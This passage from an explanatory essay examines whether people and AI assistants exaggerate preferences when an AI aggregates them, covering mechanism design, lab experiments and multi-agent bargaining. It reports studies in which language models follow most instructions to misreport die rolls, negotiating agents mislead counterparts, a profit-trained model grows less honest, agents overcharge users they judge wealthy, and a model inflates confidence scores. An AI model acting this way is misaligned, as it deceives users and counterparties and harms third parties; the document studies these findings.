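The first group tripled its claimed size, which got it everything it wanted and left the others with nothing. The payment outweighed what the group gained by lying. These experiments show that, without the payment, a group would benefit from lying in models trained on real data. However, Sun and colleagues chose the lies themselves, so the results don't show that real customers would tell them.

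Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation. The provider has to train another model to find out how the others would have done without a particular group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using versions of the model saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Alternatively, the provider could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may sometimes require the provider to pay a group.

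Measurement errors matter less. If the provider's estimate of each value is off by at most e, a group with w members can gain at most 2 × w × e by lying about its values. But VCG still has its usual weaknesses, including its vulnerability to collusion and the advantage it gives groups with more money. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

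### Advertisers inside the answer

Payments are easier to imagine in advertising, where companies expect to pay. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) considers advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a company that offers music lessons and a shop that sells instruments would both want to be mentioned. Each advertiser reports how much it values different replies, or supplies its own language model to represent its preferences.

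Ordinary VCG payments don't work here, because they keep people honest only if the system finds the exact best result, and no one can search every possible reply. Soumalias and colleagues' auction, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies and picks one at random, with better odds for replies that advertisers value and that the original chatbot would likely give. Its payment rule is designed for this lottery and makes honesty each advertiser's best policy on average, even with few candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the lottery approaches the best possible one. The platform doesn't have to retrain anything.

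A setting called τ determines how much influence the advertisers have. An extra point of value multiplies a reply's weight in the lottery by e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 1.2 when τ is 5. An advertiser can still pay more than a reply was worth to it, but in the experiments advertisers gained on average.

Users don't bid in MOSAIC. It takes their interests into account only by keeping replies close to what the original chatbot would have said, and the platform decides how close. MOSAIC is therefore impartial between advertisers, but it isn't an impartial aggregator because it leaves out users' preferences.

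### Whether labellers really do this

None of these studies documents a labeller who strategically misreported preferences in a real training pipeline. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider hypothetical strategic labellers, Sun and colleagues simulate them, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from voting theory. The pranksters who taught Microsoft's Tay to make racist remarks are a near example, but they influenced the chatbot by talking to it rather than by rating its answers.

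Paid raters probably have little reason to exaggerate. They may never use the finished model, and if 2,387 people contribute equally, each supplies about 0.04% of the labels. Exaggerating is more tempting for a hospital that is one of three customers for a shared model, or for a company whose sales depend on what the model recommends. An organised group of users could also have a noticeable effect if a developer trains on ratings from the public.

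Developers would find such lying hard to spot even if it were common, because a labeller who feigns certainty or a dislike of warmth produces the same clicks as a sincere one. To tell them apart, a developer would need other evidence of what the labeller wants, or an experiment in which it already knew people's preferences.

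## Evidence on whether people exaggerate

Economists can measure exaggeration in experiments by assigning people their preferences. They might give Chloe a card promising her £5 if her group picks quiet study, £3 if it picks the film and nothing if it picks a rehearsal. If she tells the group that the film is worthless to her, they can see exactly how far she has exaggerated. Researchers have tested many voting rules and auctions this way, but apparently not an AI that adds up several people's preferences. The closest evidence comes from studies of people training an algorithm for their own use and tests of how chatbots respond to pleading.

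### Training a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant spent two five-minute sessions with a purpose-built music player that chose every song at random. They could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Before the second session, the researchers falsely told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing new.

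People who had heard about likes and dislikes used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who had heard about listening time. Some people in the first group may have used the buttons more just because their instructions mentioned them. But the listening-time group also used about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group that heard nothing new, although its instructions didn't mention those buttons.

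The researchers also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. The promise had a larger effect on people who often used services like Spotify (4.7 extra likes and dislikes) than on people who rarely did (1.5), which makes sense if frequent users care more about good recommendations.

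Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and its counts varied a lot between sessions.

This is good evidence that people treat their clicks as messages, but the player served each listener separately, so nobody could gain by making someone else worse off. Some false reports even gave the algorithm a more accurate idea of the listener's tastes. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Chloe's zero for the film, by contrast, works only by misleading the assistant about what she wants.

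People may also be bad at gaming algorithms. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, studied how people respond to an algorithm that weighs several features to accept or reject them. Even with an explanation of the weights, participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The errors grew when the algorithm used more features or weighted them less evenly. If the assistant relied mostly on who turned up to film nights and only slightly on written requests, Chloe might waste effort on long, anguished messages.

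### Pleading with chatbots

Some users tell a chatbot that their career depends on its answer, offer it a tip or threaten it. Nobody seems to have counted how many do this, or how many of the stories are true, but enough people believe these tactics work that researchers have tested them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them".

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, asked five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each. They added lines such as "This is very important to my career!", an offer of a trillion-dollar tip or a threat to kick a puppy. None of these reliably improved the answers. The line about the user's career changed one Gemini model's score on the science questions by only 4 percentage points. A story about a mother with cancer raised the same model's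 score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points, but had little effect on the others. Some additions raised or lowered the success rate on individual questions by more than 30 points, but the researchers found no way to predict which questions would change.

Stronger emotional language doesn't seem to help much either. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added statements ranging from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" to medical exam questions and found only modest differences. Across six kinds of test, emotional openings usually changed accuracy very little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports changes in accuracy of about 2% at most.

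These tests measure whether a model gets the right answer, which users don't compete for. When an assistant divides a limited supply among users, they do compete, and a user's story makes a large difference. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with rent, medical bills or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand and varied how each person had got into difficulty. In one set, a tenant has lost their job because of weak sales, has quit to look for something better, or has been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Another version of the drinking story adds that the tenant has started treatment and has been sober for over 30 days.

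On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose problems had an outside cause than to people who had made a mildly unwise choice. Those people got $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as drinking. Mentioning an effort to recover added another $795. These differences are large, given that an equal split of $10,000 among five people would give each $2,000. The appeals came with no proof, so someone who had never sought treatment could have written the same sentence about it.

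Larger models tended to follow this pattern more closely than the smallest ones did. Newer models have since overtaken those in the benchmark, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the results give no reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem. Lukk compares the pattern with surveys of how people judge welfare claimants and doubts that models should copy it.

The benchmark shows that a better story can get a claimant more money, but it can't show how many people would invent one, because no real claimants took part. It also didn't vary how strongly the claimants said they wanted the money. A model might be generous to somebody who has been laid off but give nothing extra to somebody who keeps stressing how much they want the money.

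Real users also misdescribe their preferences by accident. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment comparing written prompts with choices as ways of telling an AI what one wants. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written prompts did, and participants often couldn't tell which method worked better for them. The gap was largest among people whose choices broke a standard consistency rule for decisions under risk, the kind of consistency that Harsanyi's theorem assumes. An assistant that finds a mismatch between Ana's message and her behaviour therefore shouldn't assume that she is lying.

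### A machine that drafts for the group

The "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is probably the closest existing system to an impartial aggregator. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Thousands of people in Britain took part in the tests, and they tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

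The experiments weren't designed to detect exaggeration. The statements weren't binding, so participants had little to gain from sounding angrier than they were, and the researchers had no independent measure of how strongly each person felt. If the same system were setting a council's budget, participants would have much more reason to overstate their views.

### Voting in the laboratory

Experiments on simpler rules, such as averaging, do give participants something to win. They are useful because theories of averaging make conflicting predictions about how much people will distort their votes (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*).

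In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants proposed ways to divide a fixed budget among several public projects. Under one rule, the group's decision was the average of everyone's proposals. Participants voted for extreme divisions, as theory predicts, when the best strategy was easy to see. The other rule was based on medians, adjusted so that the shares added up to the whole budget. Theory predicts that people will often vote honestly under this rule, but the results were mixed. The median worked well in the shared room example, where the options lay along a single line.

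People also seem to misreport more with practice. When people in the laboratory vote for a number between 0 and 20 and the outcome is the average, their votes spread towards the ends, and more of them vote strategically once they have some experience and have seen the previous result. Under Borda's scoring rule, people misreport more often when they know how the others have voted than when they know only what the others prefer. This fits the earlier point that uncertainty can make exaggeration backfire.

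### Lying when honesty pays

Experiments show that whether people lie does not depend only on whether they would gain from it. People may therefore misreport their preferences even under a strategyproof mechanism, and a false report does not necessarily mean that the mechanism rewards lying.

When Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac tested the pivotal mechanism, Clarke's version of VCG, in 2000, only about a tenth of the bids were truthful. Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori reported the following year that fewer than one participant in five bid truthfully when given only a description of the rule. A detailed payoff table raised the share to nearly half, which suggests that many participants who had only the description hadn't seen why honesty was best.

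Some of these misreports were probably harmless. In the VCG example for the shared room, Ben pays nothing for the film, and he can change his scores in many ways without changing the winner or his bill. A participant in his position gets no feedback that would teach them to report accurately. The low rate of exact honesty is therefore weak evidence of how much welfare a group would lose.

Matching markets give similar results with much more at stake. In many countries, applicants for medical or graduate training rank the programmes they want, and a central computer assigns the places. Under the usual procedure, applicants do best by ranking honestly. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the Israeli system for graduate psychology, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Nearly a fifth of the applicants they could test either ranked the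 unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, which is hard to explain as a true preference.

Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave a similar task to 1,714 American medical students who had just gone through the real residency match. Of these students, 23% misreported their preferences, even though they had good reason to understand the system and had recently received advice about it.

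Neither result shows people exaggerating. An applicant who leaves out a scholarship because they don't expect to win it is understating what they want. Such mistakes are a problem for an assistant, which would give too little weight to people who are pessimistic about their chances. They also make a strategyproof rule less valuable in practice than in theory, unless people can see for themselves that lying won't help.

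### Waiting lists and course places

Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases come from systems that give priority to whoever seems to need something most. Until March 2002, the American system for allocating livers gave higher priority to patients in intensive care. It then switched to a score based mainly on three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate than the choice of ward. The economist Jason Snyder found that intensive-care use among transplant candidates fell after the change, and fell most in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same livers. This suggests that some centres had been putting patients in intensive care partly to move them up the list.

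Fraud is possible even when claims are backed by records. In 2012, investigators in Germany found that doctors at several hospitals had falsified records to make liver patients look sicker than they were.

A more ambiguous case followed in October 2018, when the United States changed its rules for donor hearts. The new rules gave higher priority to patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart circulate blood. The share of candidates with these pumps more than doubled. Some doctors may have chosen the pumps to gain priority, and others may have had good medical reasons, but the records look the same in both cases. The pumps are also a real treatment with risks, so using one to gain priority is closer to the case of the people who worked fewer hours to qualify for a benefit than to Chloe's false score.

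Doctors, not patients, make these reports. They know the rules well, deal with them often, and can tell themselves that they are helping someone who might otherwise die. Someone who wants a quiet Saturday has none of these advantages, though everyone would get plenty of practice if an assistant managed the room every week.

Students also learn to exploit course allocation rules. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon compared the preferences that Harvard Business School students reported in a survey with the rankings they submitted for courses. Students moved popular courses up their lists, because those would fill first, and moved less popular ones down. This made students as a group worse off. Other schools give students points to bid with, but bids don't reliably show how much a student wants a course either, because a student who loves a course that nobody else wants has good reason to bid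 almost nothing for it.

### People who would rather not lie

A large body of evidence suggests that an assistant should not distrust everyone. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people "lie surprisingly little". In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and gets more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can catch them, yet on average people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mostly want both to be honest and to look honest.

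The second motive could be weaker when people report only to a machine. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) ran two experiments with 848 participants in total. In the first, people flipped a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported. Some reported to a person in a voice call, and others typed their results into an online form.

Honest reports would average 50% successes. Callers reported about 54% and people using the form about 62%. Since people could lie only about failed flips, which were about half of the total, the cheating rate was 7.6% for callers and 23.4% for people using the form. The average caller gained about 0.75 francs by cheating, out of a possible 10, and the average person using the form gained about 2.30 francs.

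People who typed their results to a person in a live chat reported only 55.9% successes, so typing doesn't explain the higher rate on the form. People who reported to an automated system with the experimenter's recorded voice claimed 60.1% successes, which means they weren't much more honest than those who used the form. People were also almost three times as likely to report eight or more successes to a machine as to a person, which fits the idea that they worried about looking suspicious.

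In the second experiment, people first did the task under identical conditions, then chose whether to report a new set of flips by phone or by form. About half chose each, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each additional success they had reported the first time. If a group lets its members choose between talking to a person and a machine, the least honest members might choose the machine.

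How far this applies to a modern assistant is uncertain. Maréchal and colleagues collected these data in 2013 and 2014, and their robot only played recordings. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people cheat less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signals awareness of what is going on than they do alone, even if it can't intervene. An assistant that remembers last month's claims and asks about them might have that effect. On the other hand, shoppers still say they would behave worse towards an AI agent than towards a human employee, mainly because they don't think the AI can judge them morally. (That is what they say they would do, which may differ from what they do, and people who send an AI agent to report for them may feel freer still.)

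The difference between the two cheating rates could change a group's decision. Suppose 80 people prefer A by 1 point and 20 prefer B by 9, on a scale that stops at 10. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by 180 to 80. If everyone exaggerates by 7.6% of the room they have left on the scale, the rate for the callers, A's total rises to about 135 and B still wins with about 182. At 23.4%, the rate for the form, A wins by about 248 to 185 and welfare falls from 180 to 80, even though people have used less than a quarter of that room.

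This calculation uses a rate from coin-flip experiments, which may be too optimistic. People know when they are lying about a coin flip, but Chloe can tell herself that she really would hate the film, and nobody, including Chloe, can be sure exactly where the line is between 3 out of 10 and 0. People are probably less averse to lying when the truth is this vague. Lying about a coin flip also takes money from a researcher, whereas exaggerating to the assistant hurts a neighbour. That might make people more careful, or less careful if they don't much like the neighbour.

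### When to expect exaggeration

The studies suggest that exaggeration will be common where the same people face the same rule repeatedly, can see what it rewards and have a lot to gain. Transplant centres meet these conditions, as do customers of a shared model or a neighbours' group that has argued about the same room for a year. Exaggeration will be rarer in a one-off decision about something small, especially if a person is listening and the claim is about a definite fact. Between these extremes, the evidence doesn't show whether a typical group using an AI assistant would stay mostly honest.

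An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether people exaggerate to an impartial AI. Researchers could put people in groups of three, give them cards with Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's values, and pay them according to the result. Each person would describe their wishes privately to an AI that had promised to choose whatever was best for the group in total. Other groups would make their case to a human mediator, or fill in scores from 0 to 10. Because the researchers wrote the cards, they could measure every exaggeration and the resulting loss of welfare.

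The most informative part would be repeating the decision twenty or thirty times and letting people see the results. In the first round, many people might describe their preferences honestly out of habit. Somebody would then lose an evening to a neighbour who had plainly exaggerated, and the researchers could see whether the person who lost stayed honest in the next round.

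## Assistants loyal to one owner: is the incentive removed or moved?

A group could try to avoid the problem by giving each member an assistant that works only for its owner, instead of sharing an impartial one. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each have their own, no assistant has to weigh Ana's wants against Chloe's, so there seems to be nothing to gain by exaggerating.

### What loyalty achieves

Making an assistant loyal to one owner removes the incentive to exaggerate when a decision affects only that owner. Suppose Ana has an evening at home and asks her assistant to choose between practising, watching a film and reading. As with the rule "do whatever Ana says", a false report can't get her a better result than an honest one, and the assistant doesn't need to know how her points compare with Chloe's.

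The argument requires the assistant to share its owner's goal completely, but developers build limits into many assistants. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models a user who describes what she wants to an AI, which then searches for the best option. The AI maximises the value she reports minus a penalty that its designer attaches to some options. Suppose Ana's assistant subtracts 4 points from anything noisy. Practising is worth 6 to her but counts as 2, so the assistant picks the film, which is worth 3. If she claims that practising is worth 10, it counts as 6 and the assistant picks it instead.

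Immorlica and colleagues point out that a user who knows the penalties and the available options can cancel the penalties by adding them to her report. A user who doesn't know the options can exaggerate too much. Suppose Ana claims 20 to be safe, and the only practice space available is a studio so far away that she loses 8 points getting there. The assistant books it because 20 − 4 − 8 is more than 3, and she ends up with −2.

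Being honest with an assistant can also cost users money if it is less loyal than it seems. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that steer users towards higher prices when they infer the users are wealthy, even if the users ask them not to. Users of such an assistant have a reason to seem poorer than they are.

### Three assistants, one room

Even if all three assistants are perfectly loyal, the shared room can host only one activity on Saturday. Suppose a booking system asks each assistant to score the three options and adds up the scores. If the other two assistants report honestly, Chloe's can win quiet study for her by scoring the film 0, as Chloe did when she reported for herself. Chloe has told her assistant the truth, but the booking system still receives the same false score.

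The assistant will probably be better at exaggerating than its owner was. People often misjudge what an algorithm rewards, but an assistant scoring three options in whole numbers from 0 to 10 can try all 1,331 combinations before it submits one.

The assistants could negotiate instead, but a result in economics called the *revelation principle* limits what negotiation can achieve. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the argument. Any form of bargaining in which each side uses its best strategy, given what the other side does, can be replaced with a coordinator. Everyone privately tells the coordinator what they want, and the coordinator works out what each of them would have done in the bargaining and carries out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained in the original bargaining by acting as if they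 wanted something else. But they were already using their best strategy, so they can't gain by lying.

Each person therefore does best, on average, by being honest with the coordinator if the others are honest, and the outcome is the same as under bargaining. So any outcome that bargaining can reach, some honest mechanism can reach too. The coordinator does the same job as a set of loyal assistants, because it hears the truth from each person and then bluffs as needed. Owners can be honest with such assistants, but the group is no better off.

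Developers could build assistants that never mislead anyone, but owners would then have a reason to mislead their assistants. Suppose Ana has booked the room for an evening that is worth £6 to her and £8 to Chloe, who wants to buy it from her. Two honest assistants might exchange these figures and split the difference at £7. If Chloe tells her assistant that the evening is worth only £6.50 to her, the price drops to £6.25, and her assistant has said nothing it knows to be false. Honest assistants solve the problem only if they know their owners well enough to detect such lies, or if owners dislike lying to them.

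The problem is more complicated when an assistant's maker has aims of its own. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, Roberson (2026) studies rival organisations that each set rules for how their own members report private information. Whether honesty is best for one organisation's members can depend on its rivals' rules. In an example from Myerson (1982), a tiny change to one organisation's rules can give the other's member a reason to lie, and no pair of rules is stable. By the same logic, an update to Ana's assistant could give Chloe a reason to stop being honest with hers.

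### Good trades that fall through

Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, some worthwhile deals fail when the buyer and the seller each know only their own value. Linking many sales can reduce this problem, as discussed earlier. By the revelation principle, the theorem applies to every form of voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining, including bargaining that doesn't ask for honest reports. It assumes that the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and that every value within each range is possible, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist.

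Myerson and Satterthwaite work through an example that shows how much is lost. In pounds, suppose the evening could be worth anything from £0 to £12 to Ana, and the same to Chloe, with all amounts equally likely. Their assistants each name a price at the same moment. If Chloe's price is at least as high as Ana's, she buys the evening at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found for this game, the assistants name these prices:

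Ana's price = ⅔ × her value + £3

Chloe's price = ⅔ × her value + £1

If the evening is worth £6 to Ana and £8 to Chloe, Ana's assistant asks for £7 and Chloe's offers £6.33. They don't trade, although any price between £6 and £8 would have left both better off. In general, they trade only if the evening is worth at least £3 more to Chloe than to Ana.

They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales this way. The missed sales are the ones with the least to gain, so the average benefit falls only from £2 to £1.69. No other form of voluntary bargaining can do better without a subsidy. A landlord who wanted every worthwhile sale to go ahead would have to contribute at least £2 per negotiation, which is as much as the sales are worth on average.

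A fixed price does nearly as well and removes the reason to bluff. If the building sets the price of an evening at £6, each assistant only says yes or no, and the average benefit is £1.50. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a well-chosen fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

Loyal assistants would often face easier conditions than these. Garratt and Pycia (*Efficient Bilateral Trade*, 2014) find that two people can trade efficiently if they want more of the good as they get richer and their private information doesn't affect their utility too much. (Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra pound is worth the same to someone however much money they have.) They also cite many results showing that the losses vanish as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so thousands of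 assistants trading cinema tickets would waste very little.

Decisions that bind a whole group get harder as the group grows if everyone has to agree and contribute. Each person can claim to benefit only slightly and leave the others to pay. Choosing how to use the shared room is such a decision, even though a single booking can be bought and sold.

### Telling a machine to cheat

The theory assumes that people take every advantage they can. Many people dislike lying, as the earlier experiments showed, but they may mind it less when an assistant lies for them.

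Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a simple machine to report for them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
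| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Chloe would be in a similar position if she told her assistant to do whatever it could to get her the room.

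When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they didn't request significantly more cheating from machines than from other people. Machines and people differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents followed roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a second task, in which under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

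The most effective safeguard was to end the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting the specific information requested. Owners who want their assistants to exaggerate won't add such a ban. The experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an inflated preference is harder to recognise as a lie than a false die roll, because the assistant may have no record of the true figure.

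Customers may also favour assistants that cheat. Participants preferred dishonest agents when Köbis and colleagues let them choose between agents based on their past reports. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an earlier experiment in which people choosing someone to divide money on their behalf tended to pick whoever gave away the least.

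Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. That paper itself found, as its title indicates, that artificial agents can increase cooperation in a game about avoiding a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated a language model about equally well whether somebody had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. In the later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. None of these studies examined exaggerated preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about what Chloe would do.

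### Agents that bargain with each other

AI agents mislead each other when they haggle, even if nobody tells them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bought and sold groceries in simulated negotiations. Each agent had a limit beyond which it would lose money, and the two sides exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. Another model rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). When one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

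They still made a deal in at least 97.5% of the negotiations. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the seller's possible limits all lay below the buyer's, so both sides would always have accepted a fixed price between the two ranges.

The models' misleading messages didn't help much either, at least in this test. The better-informed side got only 28–42% of the gains, because it made softer offers while its opponent opened boldly.

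Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit in negotiations, without rewarding deception. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One version of the seller pushed the average price so high that buyers lost money. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the two closed fewer deals, and their combined gain, as a share of the maximum possible, fell by up to 14 percentage points. Something similar could happen on a larger scale if companies compete to sell the toughest negotiator, though the researchers didn't train any larger models.

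More capable models also miss good deals. In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 negotiated over an item that cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Both knew that a profitable price existed. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, and they failed to reach a deal.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, the researchers randomly gave some people a weaker model. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when the stronger model was selling it, and for $2.45 less when the stronger model was buying. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12, but people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues,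 2025) also found large differences between models in simulated shopping, and found that some agents overspent. In a market like this, someone who never exaggerates could still take advantage of a neighbour by paying for a better assistant.

*Project Deal* also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. Perhaps overstating what you want helps even with an assistant that is on your side, but these sellers may simply have had better things to sell.

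### Platforms, shared models and the law

Many platforms hand out appointments, course places or computing time without negotiation, and a loyal assistant can exaggerate its owner's preferences to them too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent competing for a shared resource may misreport its priority or need.

Experiments suggest that whether the incentive to exaggerate is removed or moved depends on the platform's rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents submitted rankings under the Boston mechanism, which gives places first to those who rank them first. Agents that misreported often got a better match at other agents' expense. Under another rule, EADA, misreporting often backfired. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with confidence ratings. When researchers told a model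 that higher ratings would make its answers more likely to be selected, its ratings rose, even though its answers and evidence were kept the same. Scoring the model for accuracy reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it.

Even a strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee accurate reports from machines. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, a simple case of VCG. The agent that valued the item most, at 90, should have bid 90. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one. The second model still won every time, so the item always went to the agent that valued it most. They also note that A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't require honesty.

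The model underneath the assistants is another shared resource. If Ana's and Chloe's assistants run on the same model, feedback from many other users has helped shape both. A group that exaggerates its feedback could therefore make everyone's assistant more cautious or more talkative, even if each one loyally follows its owner's instructions. The developer also has to set general policies, such as whether assistants may bluff. Customers who would benefit from bluffing have a reason to overstate how badly a ban would hurt them.

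Legislators and courts face the same difficulty. Suppose a city is deciding whether to let an assistant book tables at ten restaurants and cancel nine at the last minute. Diners can exaggerate how much they value the flexibility, and restaurants can exaggerate their losses. Russell suggests that society might have to compensate Harriet when it wants her robot to help other people. She would then have a reason to claim she desperately needed the robot at the time.

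### Extra weight for the owner

A partly loyal assistant has some features of both approaches. Suppose Ana's assistant decides how to use the shared room and multiplies her utilities by w before adding them to Ben's and Chloe's. The last two rows of the table assume that everyone's other scores are honest.

| | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal total (6w) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Film total (3w + 8) | 11 | 14 | 17 |
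| Quiet study total | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Score Chloe must exceed to get quiet study | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Score Ana must exceed to get the rehearsal | 11 | 7 | wins honestly |

To beat the film, Chloe has to score quiet study above 3w + 4. If the scale stops at 10, she can do this when w is 1 but not when it is 2. At w = 2, she could still win by also scoring the film 0, because quiet study would then only need a score above 8. Once w passes about 2.3, she can't get the room with any report on that scale.

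The extra weight blocks real needs in the same way. Suppose Chloe has an exam on Monday and quiet study is truly worth 9 to her. Quiet study would then give the group 13 points of welfare and the film 11, so an impartial assistant would choose quiet study. With w = 2, the film wins by 14 to 13 and Chloe can't study, although she reported honestly. When w is above about 2.7, as calculated earlier, the rehearsal wins even with the original honest scores.

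Ana's own exaggeration becomes more effective. An impartial assistant would choose the rehearsal only if she scored it above 11, but at w = 2 a score above 7 is enough, and her honest score is 6. Immorlica and colleagues' model explains why she would be tempted to exaggerate. To Ana, the assistant's concern for Ben and Chloe acts as a penalty on the rehearsal, which she can cancel by overstating how much she wants to play.

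If all three residents have partly loyal assistants with the same w, the favouritism can cancel out. Suppose each assistant works out its weighted total for every option and a booking system adds the totals. Each resident's utility then counts w times in their own assistant's total and once in each of the others', so everyone has a weight of w + 2. The film wins whatever w is. But everyone also has the same reasons to exaggerate as with a single impartial assistant.

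### Taking advantage within the law

Russell worries that a fully loyal Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for an indifferent Harriet, and that making her strictly liable would only encourage him to avoid detection. Even if the law could prevent outright crime, Russell expects loyal robots to jump queues and find other tricks that are "strictly legal but become intolerable when carried out on a large scale". He thinks people mostly leave such loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or aren't clever enough to find them, and neither would restrain a loyal robot.

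In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson replies that other people's robots would keep Harriet's robot, Robbie, in check. This depends on nearly everyone having a robot, whereas Hanson thinks Russell imagines only Harriet having an advanced one. If robots are common, Hanson expects them to cause no more cheating than smart human servants do.

He also objects that partial loyalty doesn't solve Russell's problem, since any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or push in for her. Suppose that jumping a queue would save Ana 5 minutes and delay the people behind her by 8 minutes in total. An impartial assistant would wait its turn, but one that counted Ana's time double would push in, because her 5 minutes would count as 10. Partial loyalty does still rule out the worst cases, such as saving her 5 minutes by delaying everybody else by a total of 50.

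Hanson's reply is convincing for behaviour that other assistants can see. They can spot a queue-jumper or a cancelled booking and refuse to deal with the culprit. But they can't see whether Chloe really values quiet study at 10, and an inflated score breaks no rule they could enforce. His argument also works best if people have assistants of similar ability. In *Project Deal*, people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out, so they would have had no reason to complain. Assistants would also have to agree on what counts as bad behaviour before they could punish it together, which gives their owners something else to exaggerate about.

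### Prices, contracts and reputation

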